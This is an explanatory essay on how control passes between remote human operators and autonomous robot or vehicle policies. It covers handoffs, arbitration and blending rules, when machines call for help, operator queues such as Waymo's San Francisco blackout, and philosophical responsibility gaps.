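# Responsibility gaps when control passes between remote humans and autonomous policies

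## Remote control, handoffs and responsibility gaps

Remote control is the operation of a machine by a person who is somewhere else. Engineers developed much of it for places that people could not easily reach, such as space and the deep sea. They gave the machine a share of the work early on, because long signal delays make steering by hand impractical. Robotaxis, delivery robots, surgical robots and care robots now divide the work in the same way, as do software agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. A *policy*, the program, often learned from data, that turns what a machine senses into what it does, handles part of the task. A *remote operator*, a person who advises or steers the machine from a distance, handles another part. A *handoff* is the transfer of control between them, from the request to the confirmed change.

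Handoffs complicate responsibility because, after an accident, it may be hard to find out whether the person or the policy was in control. Some philosophers go further and argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for certain harms caused by machines. They call this a responsibility gap.

### One handoff in five steps

Suppose that a delivery robot is carrying a meal along a pavement and comes to roadworks. Barriers close the pavement, and a sign directs pedestrians into a temporary lane at the edge of the road. The robot's map does not contain this lane, so the robot stops. (The robot is invented, as is everything that happens to it below.)

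The *request* comes first. The robot's designers have listed conditions under which the software must call for a person, and an unmapped obstruction is one of them. AVSC (2023), a car-industry safety consortium, calls such conditions "triggers" in its guidance on self-driving vehicles. The robot sends its position, camera pictures and a question about whether it may use the lane.

*Acceptance* follows when an operator opens the case and the system confirms to both her and the robot that she has control. Until then, the policy keeps control and only holds the robot still. The confirmation matters because an operator who has pressed a button may assume she has control before the robot has switched over. Engineers use the term "mode confusion" for a mismatch between the state a machine is in and the state its operator believes it is in.

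The operator then studies the pictures and gets the robot through the lane by telling it where to go or steering it herself. Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots in Miami, gives its operators a game controller and several camera feeds for this work, according to Caplin News' *‘It’s kind of adorable’*.

She gives control back to the policy once the robot is past the barriers. This *return of control* needs its own confirmation. If she stops steering before the policy has resumed, the robot is in the road with nothing steering it.

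The last step is the *record*, a log of when each step happened, which commands the operator and the policy each gave, and what the operator could see at the time.

Companies report that such calls take up very little of a robot's journey. Woowa Brothers, whose Baemin robots deliver food in Seoul, says that after two years of commercial service the robots covered 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). One operator there supervises more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start. These are the company's own figures, and measuring by distance understates how much help the robots need, because a robot waiting at a kerb for help covers no distance. The remaining 0.8 percent, or 8 metres in each kilometre, may well include the most awkward places on the route.

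On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot operated by Starship Technologies entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A city bus braked sharply and hit it, injuring up to nine passengers. The city's transport company alleged that the robot had left the scene before the police arrived. Starship replied that the robot's telemetry, the data it sends back, showed it moving to a safe spot beside the road and staying there for several minutes (The Machine Record, *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*). A board member of the transport company said that the police would investigate why the robot drove off (Daily Baltic, *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers*, 2026). The police would need to know whether a person or the software made the robot move, and Starship, a party to the dispute, holds the data that could show this.

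### Taking turns and acting together

In the roadworks example, the operator and the policy take turns, which robotics researchers call *traded control*. Both can instead act at once. For example, the operator pushes a joystick to the left, the policy computes a path that avoids the barrier, and the robot follows some combination of the two. *Arbitration* is the rule that combines the operator's input and the policy's output into one command.

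Researchers use the names for these arrangements inconsistently. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues trace "shared control" to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s and "shared autonomy" to space robotics some twenty years later, and they found that researchers used the two terms interchangeably from early on. Here, *shared autonomy* means any arrangement in which a person and a policy both influence the same machine during one task, whether by turns or together. Among 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024, Hagenow and colleagues counted 12 that used traded control, in which the person and the policy take turns, and 32 that blended their inputs.

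*Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared two control designs on a telepresence robot, which lets a person look and move around a distant place. In one, the robot drove itself until the operator pressed a button to take direct control. In the other, the operator used a joystick to adjust the robot's path while it continued to navigate. The two designs produced similar results for workload, the feeling of being in control and navigation efficiency. A single study on one robot cannot settle which design is better for the operator.

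Under traded control, a log can record when control changed, which helps an investigator reconstruct an accident. Under simultaneous control, the human and the autonomous policy both contribute to each movement of the wheels, so the investigator needs both inputs and the arbitration rule to work out how much each contributed.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

The operator at the roadworks could mark a route on her screen and leave the driving to the robot, or she could drive it through herself. The car industry has separate terms for these two kinds of help. The most widely cited definitions are in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. The standard covers only motor vehicles on roads, but its terms apply well enough to a pavement robot.

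The definitions are based on the *dynamic driving task*, which is everything a person or system must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steer, accelerate, brake, watch for and respond to objects and events, plan manoeuvres, and signal to others. It excludes choosing the destination or departure time.

*Remote assistance* is information or advice that a remote person gives a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The automated system performs the complete driving task throughout, so the person does not become a driver, even by supplying a path for the vehicle to follow. In SAE International's example, a vehicle cannot get past unannounced construction, so a remote person supplies a new path around it and the vehicle drives that path by itself.

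In *remote driving*, a person who is not at the vehicle's own controls performs part or all of the driving task in real time. The remote driver has the authority to overrule the automated system's steering, braking and acceleration. Many writers call remote driving "teleoperation", but SAE International avoids that word because its meaning varies between authors.

A remote assistant can have a large influence on what a vehicle does. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. The car sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School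 Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released the report. Under the SAE definitions, the agent was not driving, because the software performed the whole driving task, even though it relied on the agent's wrong answer.

Public accounts of accidents often leave unclear whether the remote operator or the robot was in control. In March 2026 a delivery robot from Coco Robotics crashed into a glass bus shelter in Chicago. A company vice president said that poor light had hidden the glass from the sensors and that a remote operator had decided to "navigate" around a post and through the shelter, as quoted in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). "Navigate" could mean that the operator steered the robot into the glass or that the operator approved a path and the robot drove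 it. Two days earlier a Serve robot had hit another shelter in the city, and Serve's chief executive blamed three sensors that failed at once.

National definitions of remote driving also differ in borderline cases. BSI (2023), the British standards body, counts a person as driving remotely even if they only monitor the surroundings from beyond line of sight, ready to intervene immediately in a safety-critical situation. The SAE text comes close to this for vehicles that need constant supervision. One of its examples of a remote driver is a person who stands beside a car that is parking itself, holds down a button on the key fob, and lets go if a dog runs into the way. It is less clear how the SAE definitions apply to someone who watches a vehicle that is already performing the complete driving task. An operator who keeps a finger on the stop button while our robot drives through the lane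 would be driving under the British definition, but might be only an onlooker under the American one.

If no help comes, or the trip cannot safely go on, a vehicle should end up in a *minimal risk condition*, which SAE International defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Depending on the failure, the vehicle may pull off the road or stop in its path. The robot's halt in front of the barriers fits this description well. A halt halfway along the temporary lane, after the video link has dropped, would also fit, although some risk would remain because cyclists would have to swerve around the robot.

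### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Suppose the operator chooses remote assistance and marks a route. The robot sets off along the lane, and a cyclist coming round the barriers from the other end swerves and falls. To describe each party's role at that moment, human-factors engineers use four concepts that people tend to conflate in everyday speech.

*Ability* is having the means to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. Those means include time, tools and training, and AVSC (2026) gives guidance on training and assessing remote assistants. *Authority* is permission to decide or overrule something. Permission to steer is separate from permission to change who steers. For example, the robot's software may be allowed to request a handoff but not to force one on the operator. *Control* is the actual steering of events through a loop of perceiving, choosing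 and acting. *Responsibility* means both a duty that someone assigns before an event and having to answer for the result afterwards.

At the roadworks, control, ability, authority and responsibility can each sit with a different party. The robot's policy has control, because it is turning the wheels. A road worker two metres away has the ability to prevent the accident by lifting the robot out of the lane, but no authority to touch it. A shift supervisor has the authority to send a robot into the road, and gave permission by message before going back to other work. The company's rules make the operator responsible for everything that happens between accepting a case and closing it. She has no way of preventing the accident, because her video arrives a second late and the cyclist is already on the ground by the time she sees them.

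Engineers have a rule of thumb against arrangements like this one. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Responsibility is the share of the control task that a person or machine answers for, authority is the share it may perform, and ability is the share it can perform. A stop button would give the operator authority to halt the robot, but it would not fix the company's rule, because the one-second delay would still leave her unable to halt it in time. She also could not change the shares during her shift, because engineers and managers set them before the robot left its depot.

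### The responsibility gap

The company's rule gives the cyclist somebody to complain about, but it doesn't settle whether blaming her would be fair. The idea of a responsibility gap bears on that question. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. This view works well for simple machines. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

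Matthias's first example of a machine that fits less well is remotely operated. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. Matthias then changes the case so that the vehicle also steers itself and learns which terrain is easy from the ground it has crossed. It falls into a hole again. The technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer chose a suitable method and implemented it correctly, but the vehicle acted partly on data it had gathered on Mars, which the programmer never saw.

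He concluded that there is a growing class of machine actions for which nobody has enough control to assume responsibility, and he called these cases the responsibility gap. The definition that best suits handoffs is that a *responsibility gap* is a harm for which someone should answer although nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps occur. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, hold that they can arise even when the machine doesn't learn, for instance when many people and systems each contribute a part. Handoffs are arrangements of this kind.

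In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish responsibility gaps from two more familiar problems that are easily confused with them. If the robot's log is lost and no one can tell whether the operator was steering, someone may well be responsible but impossible to identify. If the operator, the supervisor and the map team all made mistakes, several people are responsible and the difficulty is dividing the blame, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. A gap in the strict sense would remain even with a perfect log and a complete list of everyone involved.

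"Responsible" also covers several different demands, and the cyclist might make any of them:

- Blame is fair when someone did wrong and had no excuse, as the supervisor would have done by allowing the robot into a lane that the supervisor knew to be unsafe.
- The duty to explain requires people to give the reasons for what they did, and the operator can owe the cyclist an account of why she chose that route even if she did nothing wrong.
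- The duty to prevent applies before any harm occurs, and it falls on the engineers and managers who could have kept robots out of temporary lanes.
- The duty to compensate concerns who pays for the injury, and an insurer can meet it without anyone having been at fault.

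## How the commands of a person and a policy are combined

While the delivery robot is in the temporary lane, the operator and the policy may both send it commands. Engineers mostly use four kinds of arbitration rule to combine them. A rule can switch control between the operator and the policy, block certain motions, blend the two commands, or have the software infer the operator's goal and help achieve it. Many machines use several of these rules together. When the operator and the policy disagree, it matters for responsibility which one prevails, and under some of the rules neither clearly does.

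### Switching and motion limits

A switch receives commands from both the person and the policy and passes one of them on unchanged. Whoever controls the switch decides which command the robot follows. This may be an operator with a button or the engineers who wrote the switching software. Hagenow and colleagues describe two common designs for this software. In the first, engineers list in advance the phases of a task that need a person. This lets people plan their time but can also waste it. If a stitching step in an operation only occasionally needs a surgeon, the robot still hands over control every time. In the second, the software estimates how likely the robot is to succeed and calls for help when the estimate is low. Control may then pass between the person and the policy many times within one task.

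A motion limit takes in the person's command and a description of the permitted motions, and puts out the same command without its forbidden part. If the operator pushes the joystick diagonally towards a barrier, the limit can cancel the sideways part and let the robot continue along the barrier. Roboticists call many of these limits *virtual fixtures*, and some surgical robots use them to guide instruments. The person has the last word inside the permitted region. At its edge, the last word belongs to whoever drew the boundary, perhaps an engineer who has never seen the site. (A robotaxi that refuses unsafe advice from a remote assistant applies a limit of a similar kind.)

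### Blending

Blending gives both parties a share in every command:

u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_policy

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, u_human and u_policy are the two inputs, and α (alpha) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the policy's share. At α = 0 the person steers alone, and at α = 1 the policy does. A switch is the special case in which α jumps between 0 and 1. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, described several existing kinds of assistance in these terms. They concluded from a user study that α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user.

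To set α in this way, the software first has to estimate what the person is trying to reach. In *Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), the same two researchers scored each candidate goal G by how well it explains the person's path so far:

score(G) = P(G) · e^(−excess cost)

P(G) is the probability of the goal before the person moved. The excess cost is how much more effort the person's path takes than the best path from the start to G, assuming the person takes the best possible route from their current position. A hand that has swung far to the left is probably not reaching for a cup on the right.

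The software then needs a measure of confidence in the winning goal. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa used c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted target and D is a cutoff. With a cutoff of 40 centimetres, a hand 10 centimetres from a bottle gives a confidence of 0.75, and a hand 50 centimetres away gives zero. They turned c into α in two ways. "Timid" assistance grew with confidence up to a maximum and never took control from the user. "Aggressive" assistance took control as soon as confidence passed a minimum.

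Eight students tried both the timid and aggressive modes on HERB, a robot that followed their arm movements, and reached for the farther of two objects. In half the tasks, the researchers made the policy head for whichever object was closer, which at the start was the wrong one. Tasks took 28 seconds on average. They took about 30 seconds longer when the policy was wrong than when it was right, and 19 seconds longer with aggressive assistance than with timid assistance. Aggressive assistance was still faster for every student when the task was hard and the policy was right. On easy tasks with a correct policy, some students preferred the timid mode even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

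A weakness of the distance formula is that confidence rises as the hand nears any object, even one the person doesn't want. Users may also disagree with engineers about how much help is right. In an exploratory study described in Northwestern University's *Shared Control*, people with and without spinal cord injuries used spoken instructions to change the sharing rule themselves.

### A command that nobody gave

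Suppose that the operator and the policy both want to get the delivery robot past a stack of paving stones in the lane. She steers 20 degrees to the left, the policy steers 20 degrees to the right, and α is 0.5. Counting left as positive:

u = 0.5 × 20° + 0.5 × (−20°) = 0°

Trautman (2015) pointed out in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* that the weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe. Suppose the person and the policy steer 20 degrees to opposite sides of some stones, and α is the weight on the command at −20 degrees. The robot's heading is then 20 − 40α degrees, so equal weights send it straight into the stones. If the stones fill 10 degrees on either side of straight ahead, the robot hits them at any α between 0.25 and 0.75.

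The operator and the policy each chose a safe direction. She may see the problem in time and steer harder, but while the policy keeps steering right, she has to steer 60 degrees left to make the robot go 20 degrees left. If the policy then also switches to the left-hand route, the robot swings out at 40 degrees, perhaps into traffic. An investigator who had only the joystick log would probably conclude that she had steered recklessly.

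It would be unfair to blame the remote operator for the collision, but this is not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the engineers who chose a fixed arbitration weight α could have calculated the outcome beforehand and had a duty to prevent it. The case is harder if the machine learns its arbitration rule from data, because the engineers then choose the training method and may never see the value of α that causes an accident.

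The simplest precaution is to put a motion limit after the blending step, where it would check the combined command and stop the robot. A limit that checked each input separately would let both through, since each is safe on its own. Stopping prevents the collision but does not get the robot past the stones.

Engineers can also change α when the two sides disagree, but Trautman saw a dilemma in this. If α is close to a half, the robot may crash. If it is much higher, the policy overrides an operator whose choice was safe, and if it is much lower, she gets no help. In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021), Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice used reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards, to train an arbitration rule that gives the person more authority at "decision points", where the robot has several reasonable options, such as two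 ways round an obstacle. At the paving stones, α would fall and the robot would go left. They evaluated the rule with simulated users, so it is less clear how real operators would respond to an α that keeps changing. Oh's later dissertation, *Adaptive Human-Robot Policy Blending for Shared Control Teleoperation* (2024), develops further rules that leave the operator as much authority as possible while still helping to prevent errors.

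Trautman's own remedy was to stop reducing the policy to a single preferred path. The software keeps several safe paths, weights each by its quality, and multiplies that weight by a measure of agreement with the operator:

agreement = e^(−(difference in direction)² / 2γ)

The number γ (gamma) sets how much disagreement the rule tolerates. Suppose the policy gives the right-hand route a weight of 0.6 and the left-hand route 0.4, and γ is 400. The right-hand route differs from the operator's direction by 40 degrees, so its agreement is e^(−2), or about 0.14, and its score is 0.08. The left-hand route matches her direction exactly, so its agreement is 1 and its score is 0.4. The robot goes left, although the policy alone would have gone right.

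Trautman proved that ordinary blending gives the best result if each side has only one reasonable option, but not necessarily if either has several. Trautman's paper contains no experiments, but *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) reports that other researchers later applied the approach to wheelchairs. It also notes that planning for every possible goal requires a great deal of computation on paths that the robot may never use.

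### Inferring the goal

With confidence-based blending, the person gets little help until the software is fairly sure of one goal. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) designed a robot arm that helps towards all the likely goals at once. They treated assistance as a problem of planning under uncertainty, called a partially observable Markov decision process. The software has the arm's position but not the person's goal, and each joystick movement is evidence about that goal.

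Suppose that a cup and a block are equally likely at first. The user pushes the joystick to the left, which is four times as likely from someone who wants the cup. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, raises the probability of the cup to 0.8, and a second push of the same kind raises it to 0.94. The software then looks for the movement with the lowest expected cost:

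Q(a) = Σ b(g)·Q_g(a)

Here b(g) is the current probability of goal g, and Q_g(a) is the cost of making movement a and then continuing optimally to g. If both objects lie ahead, the arm can move forward before the software has determined which one the user wants. If the hand is directly between them, no movement brings it closer to both, so the arm waits until the user's input favours one.

An exact solution would take too long to compute, so Javdani and colleagues used a shortcut called hindsight optimisation, which assumes that the true goal will become known at the next moment. As a result, the robot never makes a movement just to find out what the person wants. They also updated the probabilities from the person's inputs alone. If the software counted the arm's movement as evidence, it would push the arm towards the cup, treat the approach as a sign that the person wanted the cup, and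 push harder.

In the experiments that Javdani's team then ran, the robot added its assistance to the user's movement. The user could resist the help but had to keep resisting it, so neither the user nor the robot reliably had final control. The cost function in these experiments left out collisions. Goal inference would not have helped the delivery robot, because the operator and the policy already agreed on the goal and differed only over the route.

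The approach also depends on a good list of goals. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that earlier methods assumed that the software started with the possible goals and models of the user's behaviour and the machine's movement, and proposes a method that relaxes those assumptions. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, describe a robot that gives back control when no goal on the list explains what the person is doing, then observes the new task and adds it to the list.

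### What users gain and lose

Javdani and colleagues compared goal inference with confidence-based blending in a study of ten people with experience in robotics. Each participant used two joysticks to make a robot arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. Goal inference was significantly faster and needed less joystick movement, but participants felt more in control with blending. One disliked the feeling that goal inference had "a mind of its own". On a scale from 1 (preferred blending) to 7 (preferred goal inference), the average was 2.9, but this lean towards blending was not statistically significant.

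The team then tested a harder task in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017). They recruited 23 able-bodied people to position a fork, held by a robot arm, above a chosen piece of food. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, goal inference and full autonomy. Goal inference led to more successful attempts than direct control or blending. Full autonomy was fastest, followed by goal inference, and blending was no faster than direct control. Participants felt less in control with each step towards full autonomy.

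This time, participants liked goal inference better than blending, probably because blending gave them little help when they needed it. The software could not confidently predict the goal 69 percent of the time, and the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the beginning. People seem willing to give up some control if the task is hard and the help is good, which fits what Dragan and Srinivasa found with HERB. They are less willing to give up the choice of goal. One participant complained that full autonomy, though fastest and easiest, ignored "the marshmallow I wanted".

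The researchers also looked at whom participants blamed. Of the eight people whose robot failed under full autonomy, five commented on the algorithm's failure. Of the 19 who failed under direct control, only two commented on their own performance, and others said the system "seemed off" or blamed the joystick or their view of the plate. Under the two shared methods, participants did not blame the system even when the algorithm had misjudged the alignment. In some of those cases, the goal-inference method kept moving the fork back to the wrong place against the user's steering. Participants volunteered only a handful of comments, but these suggest that people who share control may not reliably report the software's mistakes.

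It is uncertain how far such results apply to professional operators. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 41 had fewer than two participants, and the rest had a median of ten. Most experiments lasted less than an hour, whereas a remote operator may work with the same policy for months and learn how it behaves.

### Assistance from generative policies

The feeding robot used goals and cost functions that researchers had written down. Newer policies learn movements from recorded human demonstrations and can generate several ways to do the same task. A diffusion policy, for example, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a movement like those in the demonstrations. A 2026 review by Hagenow and colleagues describes how people can share control with such policies. One method, Diffusion for Shared Autonomy, treats blending as a form of this refinement. Another,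 Inference-Time Policy Steering, leaves the trained policy unchanged and uses a person's sketch, a marked point or a small push on the arm to make some movements more likely than others. People can also give instructions in language. Several systems accept only one instruction at the start, but more recent ones accept corrections while the robot is working.

These methods should make a collision like the one with the paving stones less likely. The people demonstrating the task will have gone left or right, so a policy trained on their demonstrations should produce one route or the other. It may still produce the right-hand route when the operator asked for the left.

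Steered generative policies also make the operator's influence harder to trace. With blending, an investigator can read the weight α from the log. With a steered generative policy, the investigator would need the exact model version, the operator's input and the random numbers the software used, and would have to rerun the policy without her input to see what difference it made. Some researchers have tried to give each side a numerical share of responsibility. Hagenow and colleagues consider the work on generative policies immature. They call autonomy based on generative models "brittle" and argue that measures of its uncertainty need more work before they can reliably trigger a call for help.

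### Assigning control in advance

A different response is to decide who will control each step before the work begins. Small, Lee and Mann (2018), in *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control*, divided a job into steps and assigned each one to the operator, the software or a fixed combination of the two. The software tracked progress and changed the level of autonomy when a step was complete. Small, Lee and Mann expected this to reduce confusion about who was responsible and to let operators plan their breaks.

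Twenty people used the system to send a mobile robot round a mock industrial site and close four valves. They repeated the job under four arrangements:

| Who did the work | Failures in 80 attempts | Mean time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 0 | 236 s | 46.4 |
| Operator, with software tracking progress | 1 | 180 s | 40.2 |
| Operator and software, as planned in advance | 12 | 174 s | 37.7 |
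| Software alone | 15 | 105 s | 22.0 |

Most of the gain in speed on the second row came from software that measured the strain on the robot's wrist and reported when a valve was closed, so operators no longer had to test it repeatedly. More than half the participants enjoyed this arrangement most. Full automation was the only arrangement with a significantly lower workload than the others, and participants enjoyed it least. The planned division of work saved little further time and brought many more failures, largely because errors in the robot's map built up until the robot got lost. A better policy might have done well under the same plan.

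The planned changes of control also caused problems. In one task, the operator first had to line the robot up with a valve, which the software then closed. The software counted the first step as complete as soon as it detected the valve and locked the operator out, sometimes before she was satisfied with the robot's position. Some operators became so frustrated that they tried to hide the valve from the robot's camera until they were ready. The plan made them responsible for the position without giving them the authority to decide when it was good enough. Small and colleagues suggested letting operators report when they are satisfied, so that the software can take this into account before taking over.

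## Calling a remote person and bringing them up to date

The operators who hid valves from the robot's camera objected to when the software took over from them. On public roads, the software usually chooses when control passes the other way, by deciding when to call a person. If it calls too rarely, it makes mistakes that a person would have caught, but if it calls too often, requests pile up and vehicles stand in the road waiting for answers.

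### How a machine decides to ask

The simplest way to decide when a vehicle should call a remote person is a list of fixed triggers. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their self-driving vehicles use remote staff, and he later published their replies. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of what makes an Aurora truck call a specialist. Motional's letter describes a robotaxi that meets unfamiliar traffic controls at a pickup point. The car stops and sends an agent a description of the scene and a proposed plan, which the agent can approve or replace.

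Fixed triggers are easy to check afterwards, since an investigator can see whether the condition was present and whether the call went out. But they cover only situations that engineers foresaw, and they work only if the software recognises the situation. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways after two incidents, including one in which three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then recalled its software over its handling of closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). It is unclear whether the three cars called for help, and a trigger for closed lanes would not fire if the software mistook a closed lane for an open one.

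Engineers can instead use an uncertainty threshold, as in the switching software that calls for help when its estimate of success is low. The right threshold depends on what a call costs:

ask if (p − r)·C > h

Here p is the chance that the software is wrong, r is the chance that the person's answer is wrong, C is the harm a wrong action would do, and h is the harm from asking, including the delay. As an invented example, suppose that a wrong action is as bad as 1,000 minutes of delay, that people answer wrongly twice in 1,000 calls, and that a call causes a one-minute delay. The software should then ask whenever p is above 0.003. If the delay grows to ten minutes, the threshold rises to 0.012. A threshold set for quiet periods will therefore produce too many calls when the operators are busy. Putting injuries and delays on one scale is also contestable.

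Waymo sets a low threshold for requesting help. According to its letter to Markey, the cars request advice in ambiguous situations even when the software could confidently proceed, and they keep working on the problem while they wait. The software resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. The low threshold is a sensible precaution as long as agents are free, but it means that the number of requests overstates how often the cars depend on people.

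The mix of requests changes as a policy improves. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by early 2026. These are shares, so they do not show whether the total number of calls fell.

### Limiting mistakes made without asking

An uncertainty threshold is only as reliable as the software's probability estimates, and learned policies can assign high probabilities to wrong actions. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that sets the threshold from past cases. It sets an upper limit on how often the machine acts wrongly without calling a person, even if its probability estimates are inaccurate.

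Suppose that the delivery robot from the roadworks has three options when it meets an obstruction: wait, use the temporary lane or turn back. Its engineers collect n past obstructions for which they know the right action. For each one they calculate an error score:

score = 1 − (the probability the policy gave to the right action)

They then choose ε (epsilon), the error rate they will tolerate, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cutoff is the score in position k:

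k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

With 99 past cases and ε = 0.05, k is 95. Suppose the 95th score is 0.80. At a new obstruction, the robot keeps every action with a score of 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.20. If only one action remains, the robot takes it, but if several remain, it calls the operator.

At one obstruction, the policy assigns a probability of 0.70 to waiting, 0.25 to using the lane and 0.05 to turning back. Two actions pass the cutoff, so the robot calls a remote person. At another obstruction, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. Only waiting passes the cutoff, so the robot waits without calling anyone.

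The method guarantees that the right action is among those the robot keeps in at least 95 percent of cases on average. The robot can act wrongly without asking for help only if it keeps exactly one action and that action is wrong, so this can happen in at most 5 percent of cases.

A stricter limit means more calls. If the engineers choose ε = 0.01, k is 99, which selects the highest score. If that score is 0.95, every action with a probability of at least 0.05 now remains, and the robot has to ask at the second obstruction too.

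The guarantee's 5 percent limit applies to all obstructions, including those where the robot asks for help, so the error rate can be much higher when it proceeds alone. If the robot asks at 900 of 1,000 obstructions and proceeds alone at the other 100, the limit allows 50 mistakes among those 100. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. If the engineers collected their examples on ordinary days, it may not hold on a day when half the streets are closed. It also doesn't limit the number of calls, so a robot can satisfy it while overwhelming its operators.

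### The operators as a queue

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the vehicles call and how long each call takes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reported that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Waymo told the senator that the raw number of requests was not material to judging its system.

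The request rate and handling time in this example are invented. If an agent needs 20 seconds for each request, 70 agents can answer 210 requests a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars sends a request once every 20 minutes, the agents receive 150 requests a minute, which keeps 50 of them busy and leaves 20 free.

If a blackout puts out the traffic lights around 800 of the cars, and each of these calls every 2 minutes, they send 400 requests a minute. The other 2,200 cars send 110, for a total of 510. Answering them all promptly would take 170 agents. With 70, the backlog at first grows by 300 requests a minute.

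It does not keep growing at that rate, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no further requests. Suppose that a car in the blackout drives for 2 minutes after each answer before it calls again, and let T be the time in minutes from a request to its answer. Such a car sends one request every 2 + T minutes, and a car elsewhere sends one every 20 + T minutes. The queue settles when requests arrive as fast as the agents can answer them:

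800/(2 + T) + 2,200/(20 + T) = 210

Solving for T gives about 4.6 minutes. With that T, about 560 of the 800 cars in the blackout are waiting for an answer at any moment, along with about 410 cars in places where the lights work. The agents are fully occupied and answering as fast as ever, so a manager who looked only at their output would see nothing wrong.

| Invented case | Requests per minute at first | Time to an answer once the queue settles |
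|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 70 agents | 150 | about 20 seconds |
| Blackout, 70 agents | 510 | about 4.6 minutes |
| Blackout, 140 agents | 510 | about half a minute |
| Blackout, 70 agents, affected cars call half as often | 310 | about 3 minutes |

Doubling the staff helps a great deal, but a company would have to pay 70 extra people to be available for a rare event. Giving priority to the cars outside the blackout would restore their quick answers, but the cars inside it would wait about 6 minutes. The cheapest remedy is to stop the cars from sending the same request hundreds of times. If a person could confirm once that the lights were out across the district, demand would return to roughly its ordinary level.

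Real queues can be shorter or longer than this model predicts. Many of Waymo's requests end up needing no answer, which shortens the queue. But Waymo assigns each request only to an agent certified for that type, so the 70 agents are not fully interchangeable. Its most senior staff, who deal with collisions and the police, all work in the United States, while about half of all the agents work in the Philippines.

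### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* described this check as a precaution from the company's early deployment, which the company was now refining to suit its current scale.

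Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited for answers at junctions where the signals were out. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and began parking cars or recalling them to their depots.

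Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. By the regulator's definition, they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. This is the number of stops, although several accounts of that evening mention more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In over 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo said that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

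San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) counted 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city said it could not cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and it believed its busy staff had left many incidents unrecorded.

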